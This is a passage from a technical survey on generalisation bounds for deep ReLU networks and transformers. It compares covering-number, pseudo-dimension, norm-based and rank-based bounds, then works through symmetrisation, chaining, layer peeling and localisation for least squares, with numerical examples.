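*Deep Neural Newsvendor* (2023) states this bound for n ≥ P and attributes it to the 1999 textbook by Anthony and Bartlett. For outputs truncated at M, *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (2022) bounds the entropy in terms of width and depth, showing that it is at most of order (WL)²·log(WL)·log(enM/ε). More recently, *Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models* (2025) applies the method to very deep, narrow networks, and *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to networks whose outputs are bounded by a constant.

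The rounding cover of Ou and Bölcskei has entropy of order W²L·(L·log(WB) + log(1/ε)). This bound adds the logarithmic terms for depth and accuracy, whereas the pseudo-dimension bound multiplies them. At ε = 0.01 and n = 100 million, the pseudo-dimension bound for the running example is 16 million nats, compared with 0.96 million from rounding with B = 1. Rounding would give 16 million only if B were about 10^41, which is above the largest number in the standard 32-bit floating-point format. The pseudo-dimension is therefore a poor way to estimate entropy for a network that a computer can store, but it is useful in proofs about classes with unbounded weights.

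At n = 10,000 the sample is much smaller than the bound on P, so the pseudo-dimension gives no useful information. Rounding each of the n outputs separately gives a cover of log-size 10,000·log 50, or about 39,000 nats. This is less than 0.96 million, but it holds for every class with outputs in [0, 1], including one that can memorise the sample, so it cannot give a useful bound on Δ.

For averaged distances, Deng and colleagues also list an entropy bound that does not depend on n, of order S·L·log S·log(1/ε) for outputs in [−1, 1]. They add that the lower bound on the pseudo-dimension does not imply a matching lower bound on the entropy as ε tends to zero. Producing all patterns on P points requires 2^P different functions, a number that does not grow as ε shrinks.

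### Maurey's sampling argument for one layer

A very wide network with tiny weights computes a nearly constant function, yet both covers have entropy at least proportional to S. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) instead build a cover whose size depends on the norms of the weight matrices. For a single layer, they use Maurey's sampling argument.

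Suppose that a vector U is a combination of q pieces of length at most 1, with nonnegative coefficients that add up to β. Draw k pieces independently, each with probability proportional to its coefficient, and multiply their average by β. The result has expected value U, and its expected squared distance from U is at most β²/k. At least one outcome is no further from U than this, so some combination of only k pieces lies within β/√k of U. There are at most q^k such combinations. Taking k = β²/ε², rounded up, gives an ε-covering with entropy of about

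(β²/ε²) · log q.

With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the entropy is 691 nats for a thousand pieces and 1,382 nats for a million.

For a network layer, U contains the layer's outputs on all sample points, before the ReLU. Each piece takes one input coordinate of the layer, scales its values on the sample to length 1, and assigns them to one output unit with a plus or minus sign. There are at most 2W² such pieces. Let ρ be the root-mean-square length of the layer's input vectors, and let b be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the output units' incoming weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, β is at most √n·ρ·b. If ε is measured as a root-mean-square difference over the sample, n cancels, and the layer's entropy is about (ρ²b²/ε²)·log(2W²).

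### Composing the covers over layers

The spectral norm s of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the ReLU never increases a length or a distance. The inputs to layer i therefore have root-mean-square length at most ρ·s₁⋯s_(i−1), where ρ now refers to the network's inputs. Similarly, an error ε_i in layer i causes an error of at most ε_i·s_(i+1)⋯s_L at the output.

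Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky cover the outputs of the first layer, then cover the outputs of the second layer separately for each centre, and continue in this way to the last layer. The numbers of centres multiply, so the entropies add. If layer i may contribute a share α_i of the total error ε, its entropy is

(ρ²/ε²) · log(2W²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · ( b_i / (s_i·α_i) )².

The spectral norms of the earlier layers enter through the length of the inputs, and those of the later layers through the growth of the error. Together they give the full product for every i. Shares proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) minimise the sum over layers, and the result is

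log N(ε) ≤ (ρ²/ε²) · log(2W²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )³.

The factor 1/ε² comes from Maurey's argument, in which halving the error takes four times as many draws, whereas rounding weights needs only one more binary digit per weight. The bound does not contain the number of parameters, but it can still depend on the width through the ratios b_i/s_i, which lie between 1 and W. The networks in this theorem have no additive terms. One can also let b_i measure the distance of each weight matrix from a fixed reference matrix, such as its initial value.

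Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, argues that the spectral norms are hard to avoid in this construction, because a Euclidean error has to pass through every later matrix. A lower bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs on the sample, supports this. If only the product of the spectral norms is limited, the complexity grows at least in proportion to that product. The lower bound does not include the sum over layers, so it may be possible to improve that part of the theorem. Yang also finds that bounds derived without covers can be exponentially smaller or larger than the theorem's bound, depending on the shape of the matrices.

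### What a spectral norm of 2 does to the running example

Doubling every weight matrix leaves the ratios b_i/s_i unchanged and multiplies the entropy by 2^(2·5) = 1,024. With ten layers, the factor would be about a million. The following table gives the entropy of the running example for inputs of length 1 and ε = 0.1. The norm-based rows omit additive terms.

| Cover | Spectral norms of 1 | Spectral norms of 2 |
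|---|---|---|
| Norm-based, b_i = s_i in every layer | 0.12 million | 127 million |
| Norm-based, no separate limit on b_i | 428 million | 439 billion |
| Rounding, with B equal to the spectral norm | 0.87 million | 0.98 million |

The first row is the most favourable case for the norm-based cover, because b_i is never smaller than the spectral norm of its matrix. In the second row, the ratios can reach 31.6 in the first layer and 100 in the next three.

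The norm-based cover is smaller than the rounding cover only in the most favourable case with spectral norms of 1, and only at radii above about 0.04. With spectral norms of 2, the radius must exceed 1, and a cover that coarse is useless for outputs in [0, 1]. For a much wider network, with a width of 10,000, the most favourable norm-based cover has an entropy of 0.24 million nats, compared with 15 billion for the rounding cover with B = 1.

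The three kinds of cover compare as follows, with constants omitted.

| | Rounding weights | Pseudo-dimension | Weight norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Every weight lies in [−B, B] | Bounded outputs, any weights | Limited matrix norms, no additive terms |
| Distance | Largest difference over all inputs | Largest difference at the sample points | Root-mean-square difference at the sample points |
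| Dependence on ε | An added term S·log(1/ε) | A factor log(n/ε) | A factor 1/ε² |
| Dependence on S and L | S·L·log(WB) | S·L·log S | No S; the squared norm product, times at least L³ |
| Smallest when | B is moderate and ε is small | Weights have no limit and n exceeds P | The network is very wide, norms are near 1 and ε is large |

### Using the rank of the weight matrices

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) combines parameter counting with the norm-based approach. Its bounds use the singular values of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. For an index p between 0 and 2, let Q be the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. At p = 0, Q is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the sum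 of the matrix's squared entries. In between, Q is a softer version of the rank, to which small singular values contribute little.

Their cover for one layer splits the matrix at a threshold τ. At most Q/τ^p singular values exceed τ, so the part of the matrix that belongs to them has low rank. For a matrix with m rows and d columns, counting parameters covers this part with an entropy of order (m + d)·Q/τ^p. The squared entries of the remaining part add up to at most τ²·min(m, d), and a norm-based cover of it has an entropy of order τ²·min(m, d)/ε². These expressions omit logarithms and assume inputs of length at most 1. Choosing τ to balance the two parts gives a total of order

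(m + d) · ( Q² / ε^(2p) )^(1/(p+2)).

The bound for a whole network raises the product of spectral norms to the power 2p/(p+2), which is at most 1, instead of the power 2 in the spectral cover. Ignoring logarithms, doubling all five matrices of the running example leaves the entropy unchanged at p = 0 and multiplies it by 10 at p = 1 and by 32 at p = 2, compared with 1,024 for the spectral cover. At p = 0, a hidden matrix of rank 10 counts as 2,000 parameters instead of 10,000, and the required sample size grows like W·r·L² for matrices of rank r, instead of W²·L². Ledent and colleagues prove the bound for all values of p at once, so one can choose p for each layer after training. However, a factor of the width remains at every p, and the bound does not reduce to the spectral one at p = 2.

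Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that gives some reason to expect low rank in deep networks. It concerns networks without ReLUs, whose L matrices multiply out to a single matrix A. For a given A, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L times the value of Q for A at p = 2/L. Penalising squared weights in a deep linear network therefore favours a low-rank A.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Earlier norm-based bounds for transformers contain a factor C^L, where C limits how much one layer can magnify an error. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) applies the same splitting of singular values to each weight matrix, with a separate p for every matrix. The factor becomes C^(Lp/(p+2)), which equals 1 when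 p = 0.

If all matrices have rank at most r, the leading term of their bound on the gap between average and expected loss is of order √(rLW/n). The corresponding term in a 2022 bound by Edelman and colleagues is C^L·L^(3/2)·√(rW/n). If the sum of squared entries is limited instead of the rank, the dependence on depth also improves, but the term grows with width as W^(3/4) instead of W^(1/2).

Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors of both bounds for BERT Miniatures, a set of small published language models. Their factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the earlier one. The best choice was p = 0 for every matrix in every model, so the improvement came from using each matrix's rank to count its parameters. The low rank of the attention matrices is partly built in, because each attention head (one of several attention operations run in parallel) uses matrices of rank at most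 64. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with a single head per layer and no residual connections.

### Replacing the norm product by a sum over paths

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure the size of the function a network computes, rather than the size of each layer. They start with a set of affine functions with bounded weights. The unit ball at depth L consists of all sums Σ v_k·ReLU(f_k), together with their limits, where each f_k belongs to the ball at depth L − 1 and Σ|v_k| ≤ 1. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which the ball must be scaled to contain it.

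The path norm of a given network is an upper bound on this quantity. It is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along each path. Rescaling a hidden unit as described in the previous section leaves the path norm unchanged. A large weight leading into a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero adds nothing to the path norm, although it can increase the product of the layer norms.

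The balls contain networks of any width, even infinite. Nakhleh and Nowak prove entropy bounds for these balls that in many cases grow only mildly with depth. For functions of a single input, the ball at any depth is at most a constant factor larger than the ball for one hidden layer. High-frequency functions therefore have a large norm at every depth, even though deep networks can represent them with far fewer units than shallow ones.

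Multiplying weights over many layers still has an effect, but the norm of the function now includes it. In the running example without additive terms, doubling all five matrices multiplies the path norm by 32. The path norm can also be much larger than the product of spectral norms. An orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix with entries ±0.1 has a spectral norm of 1, but the absolute values in each row add up to 10, so three such layers multiply the path norm by 1,000.

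## From covers to uniform deviation bounds: symmetrisation and chaining

A union bound over the centres of a cover bounds the uniform deviation Δ only if the cover does not depend on the sample. The rounding cover meets this condition. Covers based on pseudo-dimension or weight norms do not, so they are used to bound Rademacher complexity, which in turn bounds Δ. This method can also combine covers of many radii, which is called chaining and can make the bound fall faster with n.

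### One cover and a union bound

For a loss in [0,1] that changes by at most as much as the prediction, the single-cover bound from the first section holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ 2ε + sqrt( (log N(ε) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

In the running example with B = 1 and ε = 0.01, log N(ε) is 961,000, while log(2/δ) is only 3.7 at δ = 0.05. At n = 1,000,000 the square root is 0.69 and the whole bound is 0.71. For a network with a training loss of 0.05, the upper bound on expected loss is then 0.76. Reducing the square root to 0.1 takes about 48 million sample points, or roughly 1,500 per parameter.

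The choice of ε hardly matters at a given n, but the best ε shrinks as n grows, and this puts a log n into the bound. To see how, let Λ be the largest factor by which a change in the weights can grow on its way to the output, about 5.3 × 10^10 in the running example. Jiao and colleagues give S·log(2BΛ/ε + 1) as a bound on the entropy of a cover of this kind, which is practically S·log(A/ε) with A = 2BΛ. Minimising the sum of the rounding error and the square root gives ε ≈ 0.006 at n = 10^6 and ε ≈ 0.00005 at n = 10^10. So log(1/ε) grows like half of log n, and the bound is of order

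sqrt( S·(log A + log n) / n ).

In the running example log A is 25.4, of which L·log(W+1) makes up 23.1.

### Symmetrisation with a ghost sample

If the centres depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality fails for them for the same reason that it fails for a trained network. Rademacher complexity avoids the problem by introducing randomness that has nothing to do with the sample. Write g(Z) for the loss of a function f at the sample point Z, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. On a given sample,

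Rad = the average over all signs of the supremum over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(Zᵢ).

A class with a single function has Rad = 0, because the signs cancel on average. If the losses can form every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample, Rad is 0.5, because some function has loss 1 exactly where the sign is positive.

Symmetrisation is the inequality

E sup ( R(f) − Rₙ(f) ) ≤ 2·E[Rad],

where E denotes the mean over samples. Jiao and colleagues prove it with a ghost sample Z′₁, …, Z′ₙ, a second independent sample that exists only in the proof. For each f, the expected loss R(f) is the mean of its average loss on the ghost sample. The supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum, so the left-hand side is at most

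E sup (1/n)·Σ ( g(Z′ᵢ) − g(Zᵢ) ).

Swapping Zᵢ with Z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th term but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, because they are independent and have the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ without changing the mean. Splitting the supremum into one part for each of the two samples then gives two terms, each equal to E[Rad]. The same proof works for Rₙ(f) − R(f).

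After this step we can hold the sample fixed and consider only the signs. The centres of a cover may depend on the sample in any way, since the signs are independent of it.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) writes out this argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It makes explicit a condition that textbooks tend to skip, which is that the supremum over the function class must be a random variable. This can fail when the class is uncountable, and the supremum's mean may then be undefined. The paper shows that a countable dense subset of the class gives the same supremum when the functions depend continuously on their parameters. For ReLU networks, the networks with rational weights are such a subset.

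### From the mean to high probability

Symmetrisation bounds the mean of the largest gap, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that the largest gap on a particular sample exceeds that mean by a given amount. If a function of n independent variables changes by at most c when any one of them changes, the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Replacing one sample point changes the average loss of every f by at most 1/n, so it changes the supremum by at most 1/n too. With c = 1/n, the probability becomes exp(−2nt²), exactly as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single function. Using the inequality for both signs of the gap, with failure probability δ/2 each, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

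Δ ≤ 2·E[Rad] + sqrt( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The confidence level affects only the last term, which does not depend on the class. At n = 1,000,000, that term is 0.0014 for δ = 0.05 and 0.0027 for δ = 0.000001.

E[Rad] depends on the unknown distribution, but Rad itself depends only on the sample. It also changes by at most 1/n when one sample point changes, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it as well. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, use the resulting bound, which holds for every f at once:

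R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2·Rad + 3·sqrt( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The change from E[Rad] to Rad costs a factor of 3 in the confidence term.

### Removing the loss

Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, whereas most results on network classes concern the complexity of the outputs. If the loss changes by at most K times the change in the prediction, the contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the losses by K times that of the outputs. K is 1 for the absolute error, and 2 for the squared error when predictions and labels lie in [0,1].

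The lemma does not apply to the error rate of a classifier, because that loss jumps from 0 to 1. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replace this loss with a ramp. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the margin is the label times the network's output. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ, and is 0 for larger margins. It is never smaller than the classification error, and K is 1/γ. A smaller γ lowers the ramp loss on the sample and raises the complexity term.

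### Chaining

To bound Rad from a cover we need to know how well a finite set can match random signs. By Massart's lemma, if N functions have root-mean-square size at most r on the sample, the average over signs of their largest correlation (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(Zᵢ) is at most

r·sqrt( 2·log N / n ).

Jiao and colleagues apply this to the centres of a single cover. For losses of absolute value at most 1, they bound the mean deviation by 2·sqrt(2·log(2N(ε))/n) + 2ε. The square-root term is about four times as large as in the direct union bound, but the cover can depend on the sample.

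A single cover gives a loose bound because many of its centres are close together, but Massart's lemma treats all N(ε) of them as separate functions of size 1. Chaining instead approximates each function through a sequence of ever smaller steps, so the many small differences between functions contribute to the bound only in proportion to their size.

Suppose that all functions have root-mean-square size at most 1, and take covers of radius 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For a function f, let v_k be the nearest centre in the cover of radius 2^(−k), and let v₀ be zero. Then

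f = (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_m − v_(m−1)) + (f − v_m).

Both v_k and v_(k−1) are close to f, so the k-th step has size at most 2^(−k) + 2^(−(k−1)) = 3·2^(−k). Each step joins a centre of one cover to a centre of the next, which allows at most N(2^(−k))² different steps. By Massart's lemma, the k-th step contributes at most

6·2^(−k)·sqrt( log N(2^(−k)) / n ).

The last difference, f − v_m, contributes at most 2^(−m). Because the entropy grows as the radius falls, the sum over k is at most an integral, and the result is Dudley's entropy integral. For every α between 0 and 1/2,

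Rad ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to 1/2 of sqrt( log N(u) ) du.

This is the form that Sonoda and colleagues verified. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove it with the same constants but integrate up to 1. The distance can also be stricter, such as the largest difference at any sample point, which *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses. Chaining bounds the supremum without an absolute value around the sum. To include the absolute value, one adds the negative of every function to the class, which raises the entropy by at most log 2.

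### What the integral gives when we count parameters

For entropy S·log(A/u), the integral converges even at α = 0. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of log(A/u) over radii between 0 and 1/2 is log(2A) + 1. Hence

Rad ≤ 6·sqrt( S·(log(2A) + 1) / n ).

Chaining removes the log n from the bound. It appeared in the single-cover bound because the cover had to be finer at larger n, but very fine covers contribute almost nothing to the integral. In the running example, radii below 0.01 account for about 2% of it. Chaining can't remove log A, because A appears in the entropy at every radius. For a deep network log A contains L·log(W+1), so the bound is still of order sqrt(S·L·log W/n) when B = 1.

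For classes of this kind, chaining proves a better rate but does not give a smaller bound at practical sample sizes. In the running example with n = 1,000,000, the chained bound on the mean gap is 11.1, compared with 0.71 from a single cover. The chaining argument has much larger constants, and the logarithm it removes is already small. At this sample size log(1/ε) is about 5 and log A is 25, so deleting log(1/ε) from the single-cover bound would lower it by only 9%. With these constants, the chained bound is smaller than the single-cover bound only above n = 10^6,700.

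### What the integral gives for norm-based covers

Norm-based covers have entropy R²/ε², where R contains the norms of the weight matrices but not ε. (R without an argument is a constant here, not the expected loss.) With a single cover, the bound is the sum of 2ε and 2·sqrt(2)·R/(ε·√n), which is smallest when the two terms are equal and is then about 4.8·sqrt(R)/n^(1/4). This bound shrinks slowly as n grows, and halving it takes 16 times as many sample points.

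In Dudley's integral the square root of the entropy is R/u, and the integral of 1/u is a logarithm. It diverges as α goes to zero, so we have to stop at a positive radius. The best choice is α = 3R/√n, which gives

Rad ≤ (12R/√n) · ( 1 + log( √n / (6R) ) ).

The bound now falls like log n/√n instead of 1/n^(1/4), a much larger gain than in the parameter-counting case. The logarithm appears because every halving of the radius contributes the same amount, since the steps are half as long but the square root of the entropy is twice as large. About ½·log₂ n halvings fit between radius 1/2 and radius 3R/√n. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates the integral for residual networks and obtains a harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like a logarithm.

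If the entropy contains a factor log n, the square root of that factor multiplies the log n from the chaining integral. An entropy of order log(n)/ε² therefore gives (log n)^(3/2)/√n. A term of this form appears in the transformer bound of Sakai and Imaizumi. This term comes from their cover of the vector that turns the last layer's representation into a prediction. Their confidence term is separate, as in the bound from McDiarmid's inequality.

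The table below gives the bounds on the mean gap for the running example. The norm-based columns use the most favourable case from the previous section, with spectral norms of 1, row-length sums b of 1, inputs of length 1 and no additive terms, so that R ≈ 35. No column includes a separate confidence term.

| Sample size n | Rounding, single cover | Rounding, chained | Norm-based, single cover | Norm-based, chained |
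|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.71 | 11.1 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 10^8 | 0.073 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 10^10 | 0.0075 | 0.11 | 0.089 | 0.060 |
| 10^12 | 0.0008 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.008 |

For the norm-based cover, chaining gives a smaller bound once there are about a billion sample points. The single rounding cover gives the smallest bound in every row, but only because the network is small.

### Bounding the complexity layer by layer

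For some classes one can bound Rad without a cover. The simplest such class consists of the linear functions w·x with weight vectors of length at most M and inputs of length at most ρ. The supremum over w is M/n times the length of Σ σᵢxᵢ. The mean squared length of that sum is at most nρ², because σᵢσⱼ has mean zero when i ≠ j. So Rad is at most Mρ/√n, whatever the input dimension.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, 2017) reduce deep networks to this case by peeling off one layer at a time. They limit the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Let M now be the product of these limits over all L layers. In the older version of the argument, removing the last matrix leaves its norm as a factor, and contraction then removes the ReLU beneath it. Contraction multiplies the bound by 2 here,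 because the quantity left is the length of a vector, which behaves like an absolute value. After L layers the bound is of order 2^L·M·ρ/√n.

Golowich and colleagues keep the factors of 2 but put them inside a logarithm. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n·Rad ≤ (1/λ) · log E sup exp( λ·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) ),

where E is now the mean over the signs and Rad refers to the outputs. They then peel the layers inside the exponential. For a given limit on the Frobenius norm, the supremum over a weight matrix occurs when a single unit has all the weight. This turns the length of a vector into the absolute value of one number z. Since exp(|z|) is at most exp(z) + exp(−z), and both terms have the same mean, each layer again costs a factor of 2. When all the layers are gone, the right-hand side is at most

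(1/λ) · log( 2^L · E exp( λ·M·|Σ σᵢxᵢ| ) ),

where |·| is the length of a vector. The 2^L contributes only L·log(2)/λ. The rest involves no network, and a bounded-difference argument like McDiarmid's limits it to M·ρ·√n + λ·M²·ρ²·n/2. Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

Rad ≤ M·ρ·( sqrt(2·log(2)·L) + 1 ) / √n.

The depth factor falls from 32 to 3.6 at five layers, from 1,024 to 4.7 at ten, and from about 10^30 to 12.8 at a hundred. In the table's setting, where the Frobenius norms are at most 1, the bound on the mean gap at n = 1,000,000 is 0.007, about 120 times smaller than the best norm-based entry in that row.

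The bound can still grow exponentially with depth through M, which Golowich and colleagues point out is at least 2^L if every Frobenius norm is at least 2. An orthogonal 100 × 100 matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10, so each such layer multiplies the bound by 10. The cover of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky gives a smaller bound for these matrices, since the product of spectral norms stays at 1 and R grows roughly like L^(3/2). For a ten-layer version of the running example with orthogonal hidden matrices, the factor in front of 1/√n is about 3 billion from peeling and about 190,000 from the cover, before the cover's extra logarithm. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky left open whether Rademacher arguments alone could prove their theorem.

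Golowich and colleagues remove the depth from the bound under the further condition that the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. If M/Γ is moderate and there are many layers, at least one matrix must be close to a rank-one matrix. Replacing it with that rank-one matrix hardly changes the output and splits the network into a shallower network followed by a function of a single number. The resulting bound falls only like 1/n^(1/4), up to logarithms, so it improves on sqrt(L/n) only when L is larger than about √n, or 1,000 layers at a million sample points. They also show that limits on the spectral norms alone can't give a bound free of the width, because the complexity can then be as large as a constant times sqrt(W/n) times the norm product. For networks with more than one layer, their example needs an activation that does not act on each entry separately, so it does not strictly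 cover ReLU networks.

Later work uses peeling in both forms. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) gives an upper bound proportional to sqrt(L + 1 + log d) for networks with d inputs, and proves lower bounds by showing that the class contains linear functions. In *Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators*, Huang, Zuev and colleagues (2026) report that a 2024 bound for state-space sequence models still grows exponentially with the depth of the output network. For their own model, a differential equation followed by a network, they prove a bound that grows polynomially with the network's size and the length of the time interval.

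### What each measure leaves out

Rademacher complexity can reflect structure that a count of functions doesn't capture. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with graph neural networks, whose inputs are graphs. A standard graph neural network must give the same output for any two graphs that a certain colouring procedure can't tell apart. If this procedure sorts the n graphs in the sample into p groups and outputs lie in [−1, 1], Rad is at most sqrt(p/n), however many parameters the network has. With 10,000 graphs in 100 groups, the bound is 0.1.

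Taking weighted averages of the functions in a class also leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because a weighted average can't match the signs better than the best of its members. It can greatly increase the entropy, however. For example, the q coordinates of an input and their negatives are 2q functions, so their entropy is at most log(2q) at every radius. Their weighted averages form an infinite class, made up of all linear functions whose absolute weights add up to at most 1. Sonoda and colleagues verify that the complexity of this class is still at most sqrt(2·log(2q)/n) for inputs with entries in [−1, 1].

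Both measures describe a whole class, including networks that training would never return. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, consider this the reason uniform bounds fail for deep networks, and they assign each function its own complexity. They fix a probability distribution π over the class before seeing the sample. In the simplest version of their bound, log(1/π(ball of radius ε around f)) replaces log N(ε). If π puts equal mass on each centre of a cover, every such ball contains at least one centre, so the new quantity is at most log N(ε). The bound is smaller for functions in regions where π puts more mass.

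Metric entropy describes a class at every radius, whereas Rademacher complexity is one number for each sample size. A cover in the sup norm also works for every input distribution and every loss with bounded slope. Metric entropy can also show how closely one class can approximate another, and the lower bounds on network entropy used this property. Nakhleh and Nowak bound both quantities for their norm-limited deep networks. For ReLU networks, the entropy of the one-hidden-layer class is a lower bound on the entropy at every depth, and its exponent is close to that of the upper bound when the input dimension is high.

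Two classes can have nearly the same Rademacher complexity but very different entropies. Linear functions with weights and inputs of length at most 1 have a complexity of at most 1/√n, whether the dimension is ten or ten million. At ε = 0.01, their entropy is at most 53 nats in ten dimensions but of order 1/ε², or 10,000, in very high dimensions. This difference matters for least squares, where the excess risk in ten dimensions can fall like 1/n. Rademacher complexity gives this rate only in its local form, which is restricted to functions close to the target.

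## Faster rates for least squares by localisation

The bounds so far control every function in the class equally, including poor predictors that training would never return. For squared loss, this makes them looser than necessary. The closer a function is to the best possible one, the less its excess loss varies from point to point, and the ERM is usually close to the best possible function. Localisation uses these two facts to bound the estimation error by a multiple of entropy/n instead of sqrt(entropy/n).

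### The variance of the excess loss

Suppose that Y = f₀(X) + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero at every input. Then f₀ gives the mean label at each input, so no function has a smaller expected squared loss. Let ‖h‖ be the root-mean-square value of a function h over the input distribution. The excess risk of f is then ‖f − f₀‖².

At a single point, the excess loss is the squared loss of f minus that of f₀, and it factorises:

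(Y − f(X))² − (Y − f₀(X))² = (f₀(X) − f(X)) · (2Y − f(X) − f₀(X)).

If labels and predictions lie in [0,1], the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of the excess loss is at most 4‖f − f₀‖², which is four times the mean excess loss. This bound is the variance condition. For example, the standard deviation of the excess loss is at most 0.2 when the excess risk is 0.01, and at most 0.02 when the excess risk is 0.0001.

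Bernstein's inequality turns this into a faster rate. Take a class of M functions that contains f₀, let r be the excess risk of a function, and let ℓ = log(M/δ). By Bernstein's inequality and a union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss of every function falls short of its mean r by at most

sqrt( 8r·ℓ/n ) + 4ℓ/(3n).

The average excess loss of the ERM is at most zero, because f₀ was also available. Its r is therefore no larger than this expression, which itself contains r. Solving for r gives

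r ≤ 10.5·ℓ/n.

For a million functions and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.018 at n = 10,000, while the earlier bound 2Δ is 0.059. At n = 1,000,000, the two bounds are 0.00018 and 0.0059.

A network class usually doesn't contain f₀, and then a bound of this kind multiplies the approximation error by a constant above 1. In general, such a bound needs that constant. Suppose the class consists of the two constants 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability ½ + a and 0 otherwise. The expected losses of the two constants differ by 2a. If a is 1/√n, the ERM picks the wrong constant with a probability that does not vanish as n grows, so the estimation error is of order 1/√n. But the approximation error is about ¼, and multiplying it by 1.01 adds 0.0025, which is more than 2/√n once n exceeds 640,000. Classes that contain all weighted averages of their members don't have this problem, but networks of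 a fixed shape do not form such a class.

### The basic inequality

Proofs for least squares usually start from the definition of the ERM. Let g be a fixed network in the class that is close to f₀. The ERM fₙ has an average squared loss no larger than that of g. Substituting Yᵢ = f₀(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ on both sides and cancelling the squared noise gives the basic inequality

‖fₙ − f₀‖ₙ² ≤ ‖g − f₀‖ₙ² + (2/n)·Σ ξᵢ·(fₙ(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ)),

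where ‖h‖ₙ is the root-mean-square value of h at the n sample points. The first term on the right is the approximation error, measured on the sample. The second is a noise term. It would have mean zero if fₙ were a fixed function, but training has fitted fₙ partly to the noise. If training stops short of the minimum, the optimisation error is a third term.

Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality where the labels contain estimates from another fitted network, so the error in a label has a systematic part as well as noise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the systematic part contributes at most ‖fₙ − g‖ₙ times its own root-mean-square size. The noise term requires a bound that holds for all networks at once.

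Their proof rests on two lemmas about a class of functions with absolute values of at most b. Both assume that, for some number v,

log N(ε) ≤ v·log( e·b·n/ε ),

where the distance is the largest difference at the sample points. For a single network, Chai and colleagues take v of order W²L²·log(WL).

### Comparing distances on the sample and in the population

The basic inequality concerns ‖fₙ − f₀‖ₙ, but the excess risk is ‖fₙ − f₀‖². The first lemma relates the two norms. It provides constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that, for every t of at least c₁·sqrt(v·log n/n), with probability at least 1 − c₂·exp(−c₃·n·t²), all functions h in the class satisfy

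| ‖h‖ₙ² − ‖h‖² | ≤ ½·( ‖h‖² + t² ).

Rearranging bounds each squared norm by a constant multiple of the other plus a small remainder: ‖h‖² ≤ 2‖h‖ₙ² + t² and ‖h‖ₙ² ≤ 1.5‖h‖² + 0.5t². This works because the variance of h(X)² is at most b²‖h‖², so the variance again shrinks with the mean. The proof extends this to the whole class by symmetrisation and chaining.

The remainder t² is necessary. Let h be 1 on a set of inputs with probability u/n and 0 elsewhere. With probability about exp(−u), no sample point falls in that set, and then ‖h‖ₙ is zero although ‖h‖² is u/n. Any bound that fails with probability smaller than this must therefore have a remainder of at least u/n.

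To compare fₙ with g, we apply the lemma to the class of all differences f − g. Subtracting the fixed function g from every member leaves the covering numbers unchanged.

### The noise term and peeling

For one fixed function h and noise with standard deviation σ, the average (1/n)·Σ ξᵢ·h(Xᵢ) has a standard deviation of σ‖h‖ₙ/√n. A function half as large picks up half as much noise. The second lemma preserves this proportionality for a whole class. It holds the inputs fixed and assumes sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large values are about as rare as for a normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − c₂·log(1/ε)·exp(−u), every f in the class satisfies

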